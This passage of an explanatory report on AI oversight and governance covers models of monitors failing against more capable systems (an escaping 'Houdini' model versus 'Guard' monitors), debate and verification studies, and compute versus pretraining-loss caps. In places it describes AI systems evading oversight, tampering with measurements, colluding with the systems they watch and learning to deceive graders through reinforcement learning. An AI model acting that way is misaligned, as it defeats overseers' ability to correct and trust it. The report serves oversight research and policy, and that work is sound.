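| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% | 2% |

With an advantage of 400, two steps work best. Smaller steps make each contest easier to win but add more of them. Going from one step to two raises the overseer's chance of winning each contest from 50% to 76%, which is more than enough to offset the added contest. Going from two to three raises it only to 82%, which is not enough. However small the steps, this chance can't exceed 91%, which is the overseer's chance against an opponent as capable as itself. Ten steps would succeed only 31% of the time.

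With no advantage, the overseer has at best an even chance at any step. Splitting a 400-point gap into two steps then means winning twice at 24%, a combined chance of about 6%, which is worse than the 9% chance of winning in a single step. Engels and colleagues found that in their general model, too, a single step is best if the game does not favour the overseer at equal ability. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches the total gap multiplied by 0.00576 (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 400). That is 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for 1,500. Small steps are therefore safer only if overseers have an advantage over systems about as capable as themselves.

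Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. If the same weakness decided the result at both steps of the two-step plan, the overall chance would be 76% instead of 58%. But a system that evaded the first overseer would also be the second overseer, and could let its successor evade oversight too. The experiments tested only single steps, so they do not show which effect is larger.

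Engels and colleagues then applied the model to their four games, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's rate is close to the 50% a judge would achieve by tossing a coin. The rates fall further at larger gaps.

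These figures are extrapolations that assume the straight lines continue. The models in the study had Chatbot Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no Guard faced a Houdini more than 274 points above it. The Houdinis were also following a prompt, and a system that had learned to evade oversight during training might do better.

The gap only partly explains the low rates. In Wargames, the skill of the escaping AI, Houdini, barely depended on its general ability, so the monitor would do about as badly against a Houdini no more capable than itself. Limiting the gap would therefore help little in that game, and a better monitoring arrangement would help more. Engels and colleagues recommend arrangements in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from general ability than its opponent does.

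### Measurements from 2026

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that AI monitors without access to an agent's reasoning tended to miss more when the agent's time horizon was longer relative to their own. A limit on the gap between a system and its overseers would require measuring both on one scale. The ratio of time horizons does this for AI monitors, but not for the people who use them.

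Some oversight failures have little to do with the capability gap. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors and found that their accuracy averaged 39 percentage points below the best that the available information allowed. More capable models did not clearly do better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. A 20-line program could reach the best possible accuracy. When the researchers told seven of the models which things to compare, their average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. This suggests that the monitors were mostly capable enough for the job but failed to work out what to compare without being told.

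Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested whether models use this reasoning by editing it and checking whether the final answer changed to match. On problems with too many steps for a model to solve internally, larger models followed the edited reasoning more consistently, up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Other researchers had found that more capable models tend to be harder to monitor. Both findings can be true because a model can solve an easy problem without using the reasoning it writes. As models improve, more problems become easy for them, so a monitor may learn less from the written reasoning on the same task.

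Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human oversight by having non-experts judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy on two-answer questions rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which still left individual judges wrong about two times in five. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

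Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who wants to replace human judges with weaker AI models can't assume that debate will help those models too.

### Checking and producing

An overseer does not always have to match the system it oversees, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A person who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a verifier with modest computing power can reliably catch false claims by questioning an untrusted prover with unlimited power. This works even for claims about who would win certain board games with perfect play, and the verifier does not need to understand the winning strategy.

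Unlike Shamir's verifier, people make mistakes when they check claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose, for illustration, that these rates are 50% and 5%. A false claim then passes one round at most 55% of the time, and ten independent rounds less than 0.3% of the time. But the person would complete all ten rounds without a mistake only about 60% of the time, so rejecting a claim after a single failed check would also reject many true ones. The rounds also might not be independent, because a persuasive system could lead the person into the same mistake every time.

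Checking works best in mathematics. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has a small trusted core that checks a proof by the same rules whether a student or a superintelligence wrote it. Mathematicians can also export proofs and check them independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and many came with Lean code.

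Someone still has to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how to test this. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Most other work is harder to check formally, because nobody can state its requirements as precisely as a theorem.

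The quantity of AI output is a further problem. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that mathematicians come to accept a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that a flood of machine-made proofs will use up their limited attention. A machine-checked proof is correct whether or not anybody reads it, so the objection concerns understanding more than correctness. The objection is stronger outside mathematics, where people have to do more of the checking. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as a person would take to produce it, and AI systems produce a hundred times as much as people used to, checking it all takes ten times as long as people used to spend producing work.

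In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) directly measured the advantage of checking answers over producing them. Models that could solve 60–74% of a set of problems correctly judged 76–91% of proposed answers. The researchers then had weaker models judge stronger models' answers, with or without a critic's comments. The critic helped in three of five pairings, those in which it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections rather than just summarising them.

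The size of the gap did not determine which overseers benefited. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the critic's comments improved its judgements considerably. Qwen3-4B was much closer to the model it was judging, at 52% compared with 65%, and did not benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they are evidence against any limit that assumes the same gap is equally safe for every overseer.

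The best form of help also depends on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements together instead of debating. This improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train a model and found that an extra round of rebuttal largely made up for a weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing, but they tested only the judging of finished answers.

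### People who also have AI

Overseers can use AI too, so comparing a system with an unaided person exaggerates the gap. Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions and an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, people scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. But the researchers left out one participant in each group of five who had done better alone than the assistant, because the experiment was about people who needed help. *READY or Not* (2026) also cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone, so an overseer with an AI assistant may do worse than the better of the two would alone.

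Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that independent AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. She expects agents to keep an advantage in fast work, because using a tool takes time, but a smaller one in large, important decisions, where a short delay matters little. If so, the gap overseers can tolerate depends on how much time they have. A person with good tools might review a proposed drug trial adequately but be far too slow to supervise a cyberattack in progress.

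Grace also notes that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the century. She allows an exception where success depends on the few best people in a field. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to a certain difficulty, a machine only slightly better than them can solve problems that nobody in the world can. OpenAI's October manuscripts are a good example.

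The best-known argument that people with AI could hold their own comes from Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, an essay from 2022. They distinguish short-term goals, such as writing software or designing a bridge, from long-term goals, such as leading a company for a decade. Others can evaluate a piece of short-term work on its own merits, while a long-term strategy proves itself only after years. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

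1. For AI to take control, a system with long-term goals would have to defeat people who have powerful short-term AI on their side.
2. Short-term AI will supply most of AI's useful abilities, including engineering, science and computer security.
3. Long-term planning is where extra intelligence helps least, because the world becomes unpredictable at long range, as the weather does.
4. So a long-term AI would have no overwhelming advantage over people with short-term AI.

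They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt that the first would easily win. They cite Swedish army tests as evidence that leadership depends less on raw intelligence. The heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. One commenter replied that companies also select leaders for experience and other abilities, and don't always choose the best person, so the figures are weak evidence of how much intelligence helps with planning.

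The third step matters less if a system can rely on feedback instead of long-range plans. Chess also gives a reason to doubt that people will keep contributing to teams with AI. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that organisers seem to have stopped holding major tournaments for such teams once the programs became much stronger, presumably because the people no longer added anything.

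The boundary between short-term and long-term work has also moved. At their recent pace, time horizons would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. This does not refute Barak and Edelman, because the tasks used to measure time horizons still have results that somebody can grade at the end. But "short-term AI" may soon include projects too long for a person to follow closely.

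The commenter mainly objected that people may not be able to trust their short-term AI. If a developer trains a system on results and later discovers that it has been tampering with the measurements, training against these cases could teach it not to tamper, or to tamper only in ways nobody will discover later. In the second case, the system would have a long-term aim even though nobody had trained it to plan far ahead. If many systems learned to do this, the ones defending people might side with the ones they were supposed to watch. Another participant doubted that so much tampering could stay hidden, and expected companies to act once it cost them money. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore depends on overseers having AI tools whose honesty they can check independently.

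### Repeated chances

Each game in Engels and colleagues' study ends with a single winner, but a real organisation can check a system's work many times, in several ways, and can often repair the damage when a check misses something. Repeated checks can make a large difference. Suppose overseers catch only 10% of a system's harmful acts. If one act is enough for a catastrophe, the system succeeds 90% of the time. If it needs 20 acts, and overseers shut it down the first time they catch it, it succeeds only 12% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). Organisations can increase the number of acts a system needs by withholding money, accounts and authority.

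Repetition can also favour the system. If every new model or major deployment brings some chance of permanently losing control, these chances add up. Engels and colleagues describe this with a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to 50%:

half-life = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of losing control on each occasion and τ is the time between occasions. A 1% risk every month gives a half-life of 69 months, or less than six years, while the same risk once a year gives a half-life of 69 years.

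Organisations also have to use the oversight they are capable of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, since a company may skip checks to save time or money. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody had yet documented a leading AI company using methods such as debate in production.

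### From a tolerable failure rate to a maximum gap

If the formula from the invented example were accurate, finding the largest safe gap would be simple. For a single step, with a tolerable failure rate *f*, it is

d = a − 400 × log₁₀((1 − f)/f)

With an overseer's advantage of 400 points, a 10% failure rate allows the system to be 18 points more capable than its overseer. With the same advantage and a 1% failure rate, the overseer would have to be 398 points more capable than the system. Overseeing a system 400 points ahead with a 1% failure rate would take an advantage of almost 1,200 points.

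Nobody yet knows the numbers to put into this formula for a real system. The first is the overseer's advantage, and any error in it changes the permitted gap by the same number of points. Developers would have to measure this advantage for the oversight they use, against systems trying hard to evade it, and measure it again as both sides improve, because their slopes may differ. They would also need a scale that can rate both models and teams of people, tools and procedures, since Chatbot Arena rates only models.

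Low failure rates take many tests to confirm. To be 95% confident that oversight fails less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 independent trials without a failure. To be as confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 times, the developer needs about 30,000 such trials. Even then, researchers would learn little about a more capable system unless they knew how the failure rate changes with capability beyond the range they tested.

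The tolerable failure rate depends on how often a system gets a chance to escape control and whether people could recover if it did. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation for nuclear reactors. Regulators could set these limits knowing that people could investigate an accident and improve the next design. If losing control of a superintelligence were permanent, the rate would have to be low enough to keep the total risk acceptable across every occasion on which it might happen. Keeping the total risk below 10% over 100 occasions, for example, would require a failure rate of about 0.1% on each.

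## Choosing what to limit: training compute or pretraining loss

Nobody can measure how well overseers cope with a system until there is a system to test, and by then the developer may already have something dangerous on its servers. A limit on training compute or pretraining loss can take effect earlier, because developers know both quantities before a model is finished. They set training compute when they plan the run. They can forecast pretraining loss from smaller runs, monitor it during training, and stop at an agreed value.

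### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers started with compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who neglect them. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can change the compute threshold.

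In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same threshold in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to apply the threshold from January 2027. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

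These thresholds trigger duties, but a developer that carries out those duties may train a model of any size. A threshold that is good enough for deciding which models deserve a closer look can still be far too crude for deciding which to ban.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for thresholds based on training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), because more compute generally produces more capable models, developers can calculate the amount before they start, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. They recommend compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination by other means.

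Outsiders can check compute because large training runs need a lot of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Chip sales, power contracts and satellite images give some indication of a site that big. But each generation of faster chips shrinks the site needed for the same run, and a developer can spread a run over several sites.

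### How a fixed compute cap loosens

Suppose better methods make training *k* times as efficient every year. After *t* years, a cap of *C* operations allows a model as good as one that would have taken

C × k^t

operations when the cap began.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes *k* about 2.8. Their 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months, which puts *k* between 1.8 and 5.3. Epoch AI later estimated larger efficiency gains using its capability index, which is based on benchmark scores instead of loss, so *k* may now be in the upper part of this range. The table shows how many times larger the effective compute allowed by a fixed cap would become.

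| Years after the cap begins | k = 1.8 | k = 2.8 | k = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 23 | 147 |
| 5 | 20 | 181 | 4,096 |

On the middle estimate, a developer under a cap of 10²⁶ operations could, after three years, build a model that would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. To keep the cap equally strict, regulators would have to lower it to 3.5 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three. The last figure is less than half the European threshold, and many more companies could afford a training run of that size.

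A cap might slow these gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the historical improvement came from methods that help larger models more, and that efficiency had improved much more slowly for small models. If nobody could train larger models, *k* might therefore fall below its historical value. But these loss-based estimates of *k* cover only pretraining, and improvements in post-training and inference add further gains.

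Thresholds that only trigger duties have a different problem, because more and more models cross them. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but such a threshold could not serve as a cap, because it would rise whenever somebody trained a larger model.

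### Hooker's and Caputo's objections

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed compute threshold. She found no clear justification for any of the thresholds lawmakers had set. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a far larger model with 180 billion parameters that was released a year earlier, in 2023. At six operations per parameter per token, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training Llama took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many.

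Hooker also notes that it is hard to decide which operations count. A developer can train a large model and then train a small one to imitate its answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. If only the final run counts, the small model looks harmless. California's law partly addresses this by also counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

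Her comparison of Falcon with Llama mostly illustrates *k*, since a year of better methods and much more training data separates the two. Among models built at the same time with similar methods, more compute still tends to mean more ability, so a compute threshold is good enough for a first filter as long as somebody keeps it updated. This reply is weaker as a defense of a cap, because a developer at the cap has a strong incentive to find ways to get more ability from the same compute.

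Nicholas Caputo (2025) makes a different objection in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Laws based on training compute assume that progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs, which only a few companies can afford. Reasoning models get much of their ability in other ways, including from computation they use while answering. If progress shifts to these methods, regulators will be watching the wrong activity, and developers the law doesn't cover may produce models with dangerous abilities. Caputo recommends more transparency from developers and a search for new bottlenecks that regulators could monitor.

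Part of his evidence was that gains from pretraining seemed to be running out, but OpenAI's figures now show large gains from it in 2026. His objection still holds because it only requires that other routes to capability exist. A regulator could count all post-training compute, but no limit on training compute covers the compute customers use for inference after release.

### Limiting research compute

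A newer proposal applies to a whole company instead of a single model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor verify the disclosures, and that companies then limit the share used to improve capabilities. In their illustration, the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share used for safety research more than doubles.

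A limit on research compute would close a gap in caps on training runs by slowing the search for better methods, which is the source of *k*. Researchers find these methods by running many experiments, most of them far too small to reach any threshold for a single run. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

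A limit set as a share of compute also loosens as a company grows. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 19% of the company's compute reduces the compute for that research by a factor of 3.4. But if the company's total compute doubled every year, its capabilities researchers would have as much compute as before after 21 months.

The cap also needs a definition of capabilities research that companies can't easily get around. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start by noting that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade. They narrow the definition so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and on serving outside customers, since serving customers also spreads knowledge of what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities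 research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They ignore activities that use little compute, which is sensible for a rule about compute, although a very valuable idea can take hardly any compute to come up with.

### The case for loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, while acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The last column below converts each loss into perplexity.

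| Model or stage | Pretraining loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Transformative abilities, as OpenAI expects | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

These losses are much lower than the 1.94 calculated earlier for DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, mostly because code is more predictable than ordinary text. At a loss of 0.69, a model would on average be as uncertain about the next token as about a coin toss, and could be used to compress OpenAI's code to about one bit per token. The range comes from OpenAI's expectations about what its models will be able to do, not from any special change in prediction at 0.69, and researchers dispute how well anyone can match abilities to values of loss.

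The main advantage of loss over compute is that it takes account of better training methods. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a commenter from METR who prefers loss to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute. The scaling law described earlier gives an idea of the size of the effect. If a developer balances model size and data well, the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum *E* shrinks in proportion to

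C^(−ab/(a+b))

where *C* is compute. With DeepMind's constants, the exponent is about −0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of this part of the loss. With *k* at 2.8, a developer that uses the same compute every year would remove about 15% a year. Under a compute cap, the developer keeps that gain. Under a loss cap, it has to use less compute each year to stay at the same value, so the cap works like a compute cap that regulators tighten *k*-fold every year without having to estimate *k*.

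Loss also has practical advantages. It keeps falling after models have mastered the available benchmarks, and measuring it only requires running the model on a fixed text, without finding the right prompts or tools. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has called it a natural metric to build limits around.

### How quickly loss is falling

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The time a developer would take to get from 0.76 to 0.69, in the middle of the range where OpenAI expects transformative abilities, depends heavily on which line continues:

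- old slope: 0.07 / 0.022 = 3.2 years
- new slope: 0.07 / 0.156 = 0.45 years, or about 5.4 months

The exact ratio between the slopes is uncertain. METR's estimates range from four to ten times faster, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). If the old slope is right, those ratios give about four to ten months.

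The old slope is not a steady rate either. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, but Don't Worry About the Vase notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. A straight line fits neither the big drop nor the plateau that followed it well.

### Why the slope changed

The five-month estimate assumes that whatever made loss fall faster in 2026 will continue. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that much of the change was OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. During that time, its researchers kept finding better methods and its stock of chips grew. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use its spare compute in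 one or more larger runs. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, which is enough time for a very large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be better than this one to be accepted.

If gw is right, the new slope will flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog, so the average over the whole period is a better estimate of the underlying pace. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91. If OpenAI had reached about 0.76 by October 2026, when it released its mathematics manuscripts, loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. At that pace, getting to 0.69 would take about 20 months. But even if the backlog explanation is right, there is no reason to expect a return to the old slope of 0.022, because the plateau was part of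 the delay. AI systems may also be speeding up pretraining research by now, which could keep progress fast after the backlog is gone.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of the curve. Developers have emphasised code more in training recent models, so loss on code may have improved faster than loss in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how much the choice of text matters, using models whose weights anyone can download. Their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material correlated strongly. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but does not rule it out for OpenAI, which uses its own models and test data. Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt that the break is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. It also mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph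 may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o.

The choice of tokenizer could change the measured loss a lot. Suppose a model needs 900 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) to encode a file. The loss is 0.90 per token if the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 if it cuts the file into 900 longer ones, although the model predicts the file equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem. A change of tokenizer in 2024 could distort the comparison between GPT-4 and later models, but it would not by itself explain a break in 2026.

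Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a noticeable matching acceleration after February 2026, which is also puzzling. Techkoll describes a METR research note of 5 December in which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better token use in different proportions over time.

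An invented example shows how this could hide a break. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. Before 2026, better pretraining contributes 2 of these points and better use of output tokens contributes 13. From 2026, pretraining contributes 12 and output tokens 3. Loss would then fall much faster, but the index would keep rising at the same rate. The opposite seems to have happened in 2024, when growth in the ECI nearly doubled while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

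The explanation is tentative, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. If the explanation is correct, a cap on loss would have done little to slow OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 but would slow it considerably in 2026. Nobody can predict whether the cap would have a large or small effect in the following year.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so only the slope of its curve, not the values, can be compared with OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account, because a company without a backlog would have less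 catching up to do.

Kaplan regards pretraining loss as an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them. The first is that loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. The scores of four OpenAI models diverge further from their losses.

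| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic calls this index AECI. Its scores for GPT-4o and o3 are close to those on Epoch AI's index, 128 and 147. The two models differ in loss by 0.002, about one month of progress on METR's old slope, but they differ in capability by more than a year of progress at the frontier, which Epoch AI puts at 16.6 points a year. A loss limit of 0.88 would have kept OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but allowed it to build o3, the more capable model.

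Defenders of loss can answer that GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and would presumably have scored higher with the post-training that OpenAI gave o3, so its lower loss did indicate greater potential. This is a reasonable defence of loss as an early warning, but a cap on loss would still have the problem that two models with the same potential can differ by 22 points in what they can already do.

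The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers can change the reported loss through their choices about training and test format. The third is that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to gain capability. One reason is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, including results that only look good, so it can teach a model to deceive the grader, which plain text prediction does not reward. It is hard to say how strong the push would be, because developers already invest heavily in reinforcement learning without a cap.

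### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov, who did the work at the research group Aether, put a number on the first drawback. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and fitted the formula

ECI = c − b × loss + g × t

where *t* is the release date in years, *b* is the gain in the index from a lower loss, and *g* is the yearly gain at a fixed loss. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov found that *g* was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Models at a fixed loss therefore improved 52% as fast as the frontier, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%.

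If this held under a cap, limiting loss would roughly halve the speed of progress. With loss frozen, the best open-weight models would take about 35 months to gain another 20 points on the ECI, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, instead of about 18 months without a cap. The extra 17 months would be valuable to a society that needs more time to prepare. But if systems 20 points above today's would be uncontrollable, a loss cap alone would probably not be enough, because it would only delay them.

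The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Under a cap, companies would move money and researchers from pretraining into post-training, and *g* would probably rise, which is why Ivanov treats halving as the most that a cap could achieve. But developers of open-weight models often train them on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of the gains at a fixed loss may come from better pretraining at other companies. Those gains would stop if every company kept to the cap. Ivanov says he does not know how well his results transfer to closed models, or to a world where pretraining can no longer improve.

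The formula explains a high share of the variation, which also favours limiting loss. Among reasoning models released at about the same time, the one with the lower loss usually has the higher score. GPT-4o and o3 are a poor guide to such comparisons because only o3 reasons at length.

### Reporting a worse number

Developers normally want their models to look as capable as possible, but under a cap they would want them to look less capable, and loss is easy to make worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some tokens in the test, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

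A milder version would be harder to notice. A developer could train a model to reserve 10% of its probability at every step for a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. Every correct token would then get 90% of the probability it would otherwise have had, which adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would have a measured loss of 0.865, about the same as GPT-4.5's. When running the model, the developer could exclude the meaningless token without losing any capability.

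An auditor with access to the model could find this trick by checking where the model assigns probability. Choices with an innocent explanation are harder to catch. For example, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining, measure the loss on code, and then add the code in a later training stage under another name. To prevent this, the rule would have to say where pretraining ends, and auditors would have to measure loss again after each later stage. Those later measurements would be harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning can itself make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

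Small errors in measuring loss also matter. On DeepMind's curve, lowering the loss of its 70-billion-parameter model by 0.01 takes about 30% more compute. On METR's new slope for OpenAI, 0.01 is about three weeks of progress, and the range from 0.70 to 0.68 is about seven weeks. A measurement based on a small sample of one company's code may not be precise enough for setting a limit just above 0.70.

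A limit shared by several companies would also need a shared test. OpenAI will not hand its private code to Anthropic, and a public text would end up in training data, which would lower the loss without making the model more capable. An independent body could keep a secret collection of recent text, run each company's model on it and report the loss per character. It would need access to the base model (the model before post-training), which companies rarely release. Compute is easier for outsiders to check because much of the evidence is in chips and electricity bills. Until that body exists, companies could still limit themselves to a stated fall in loss on their own tests, but outsiders would have to trust their figures.

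### Combining measures

Caps on training compute and on pretraining loss leave open different ways to increase capability. A compute cap that counts reinforcement learning, as California's definition does, limits how much reinforcement learning a developer can do, but pretraining can still improve by becoming more efficient. A loss cap limits pretraining however efficient it becomes, but does not limit reinforcement learning. A developer subject to both caps could still improve its models by making reinforcement learning more compute-efficient and by using more inference compute.

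Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about which other measurements to use and how much weight to give to loss. A few days before Kaplan's reply, Don't Worry About the Vase had criticised Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan has now named some alternatives. According to oaoage, he wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan also describes the evidence so far as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is not yet a solid science of alignment.

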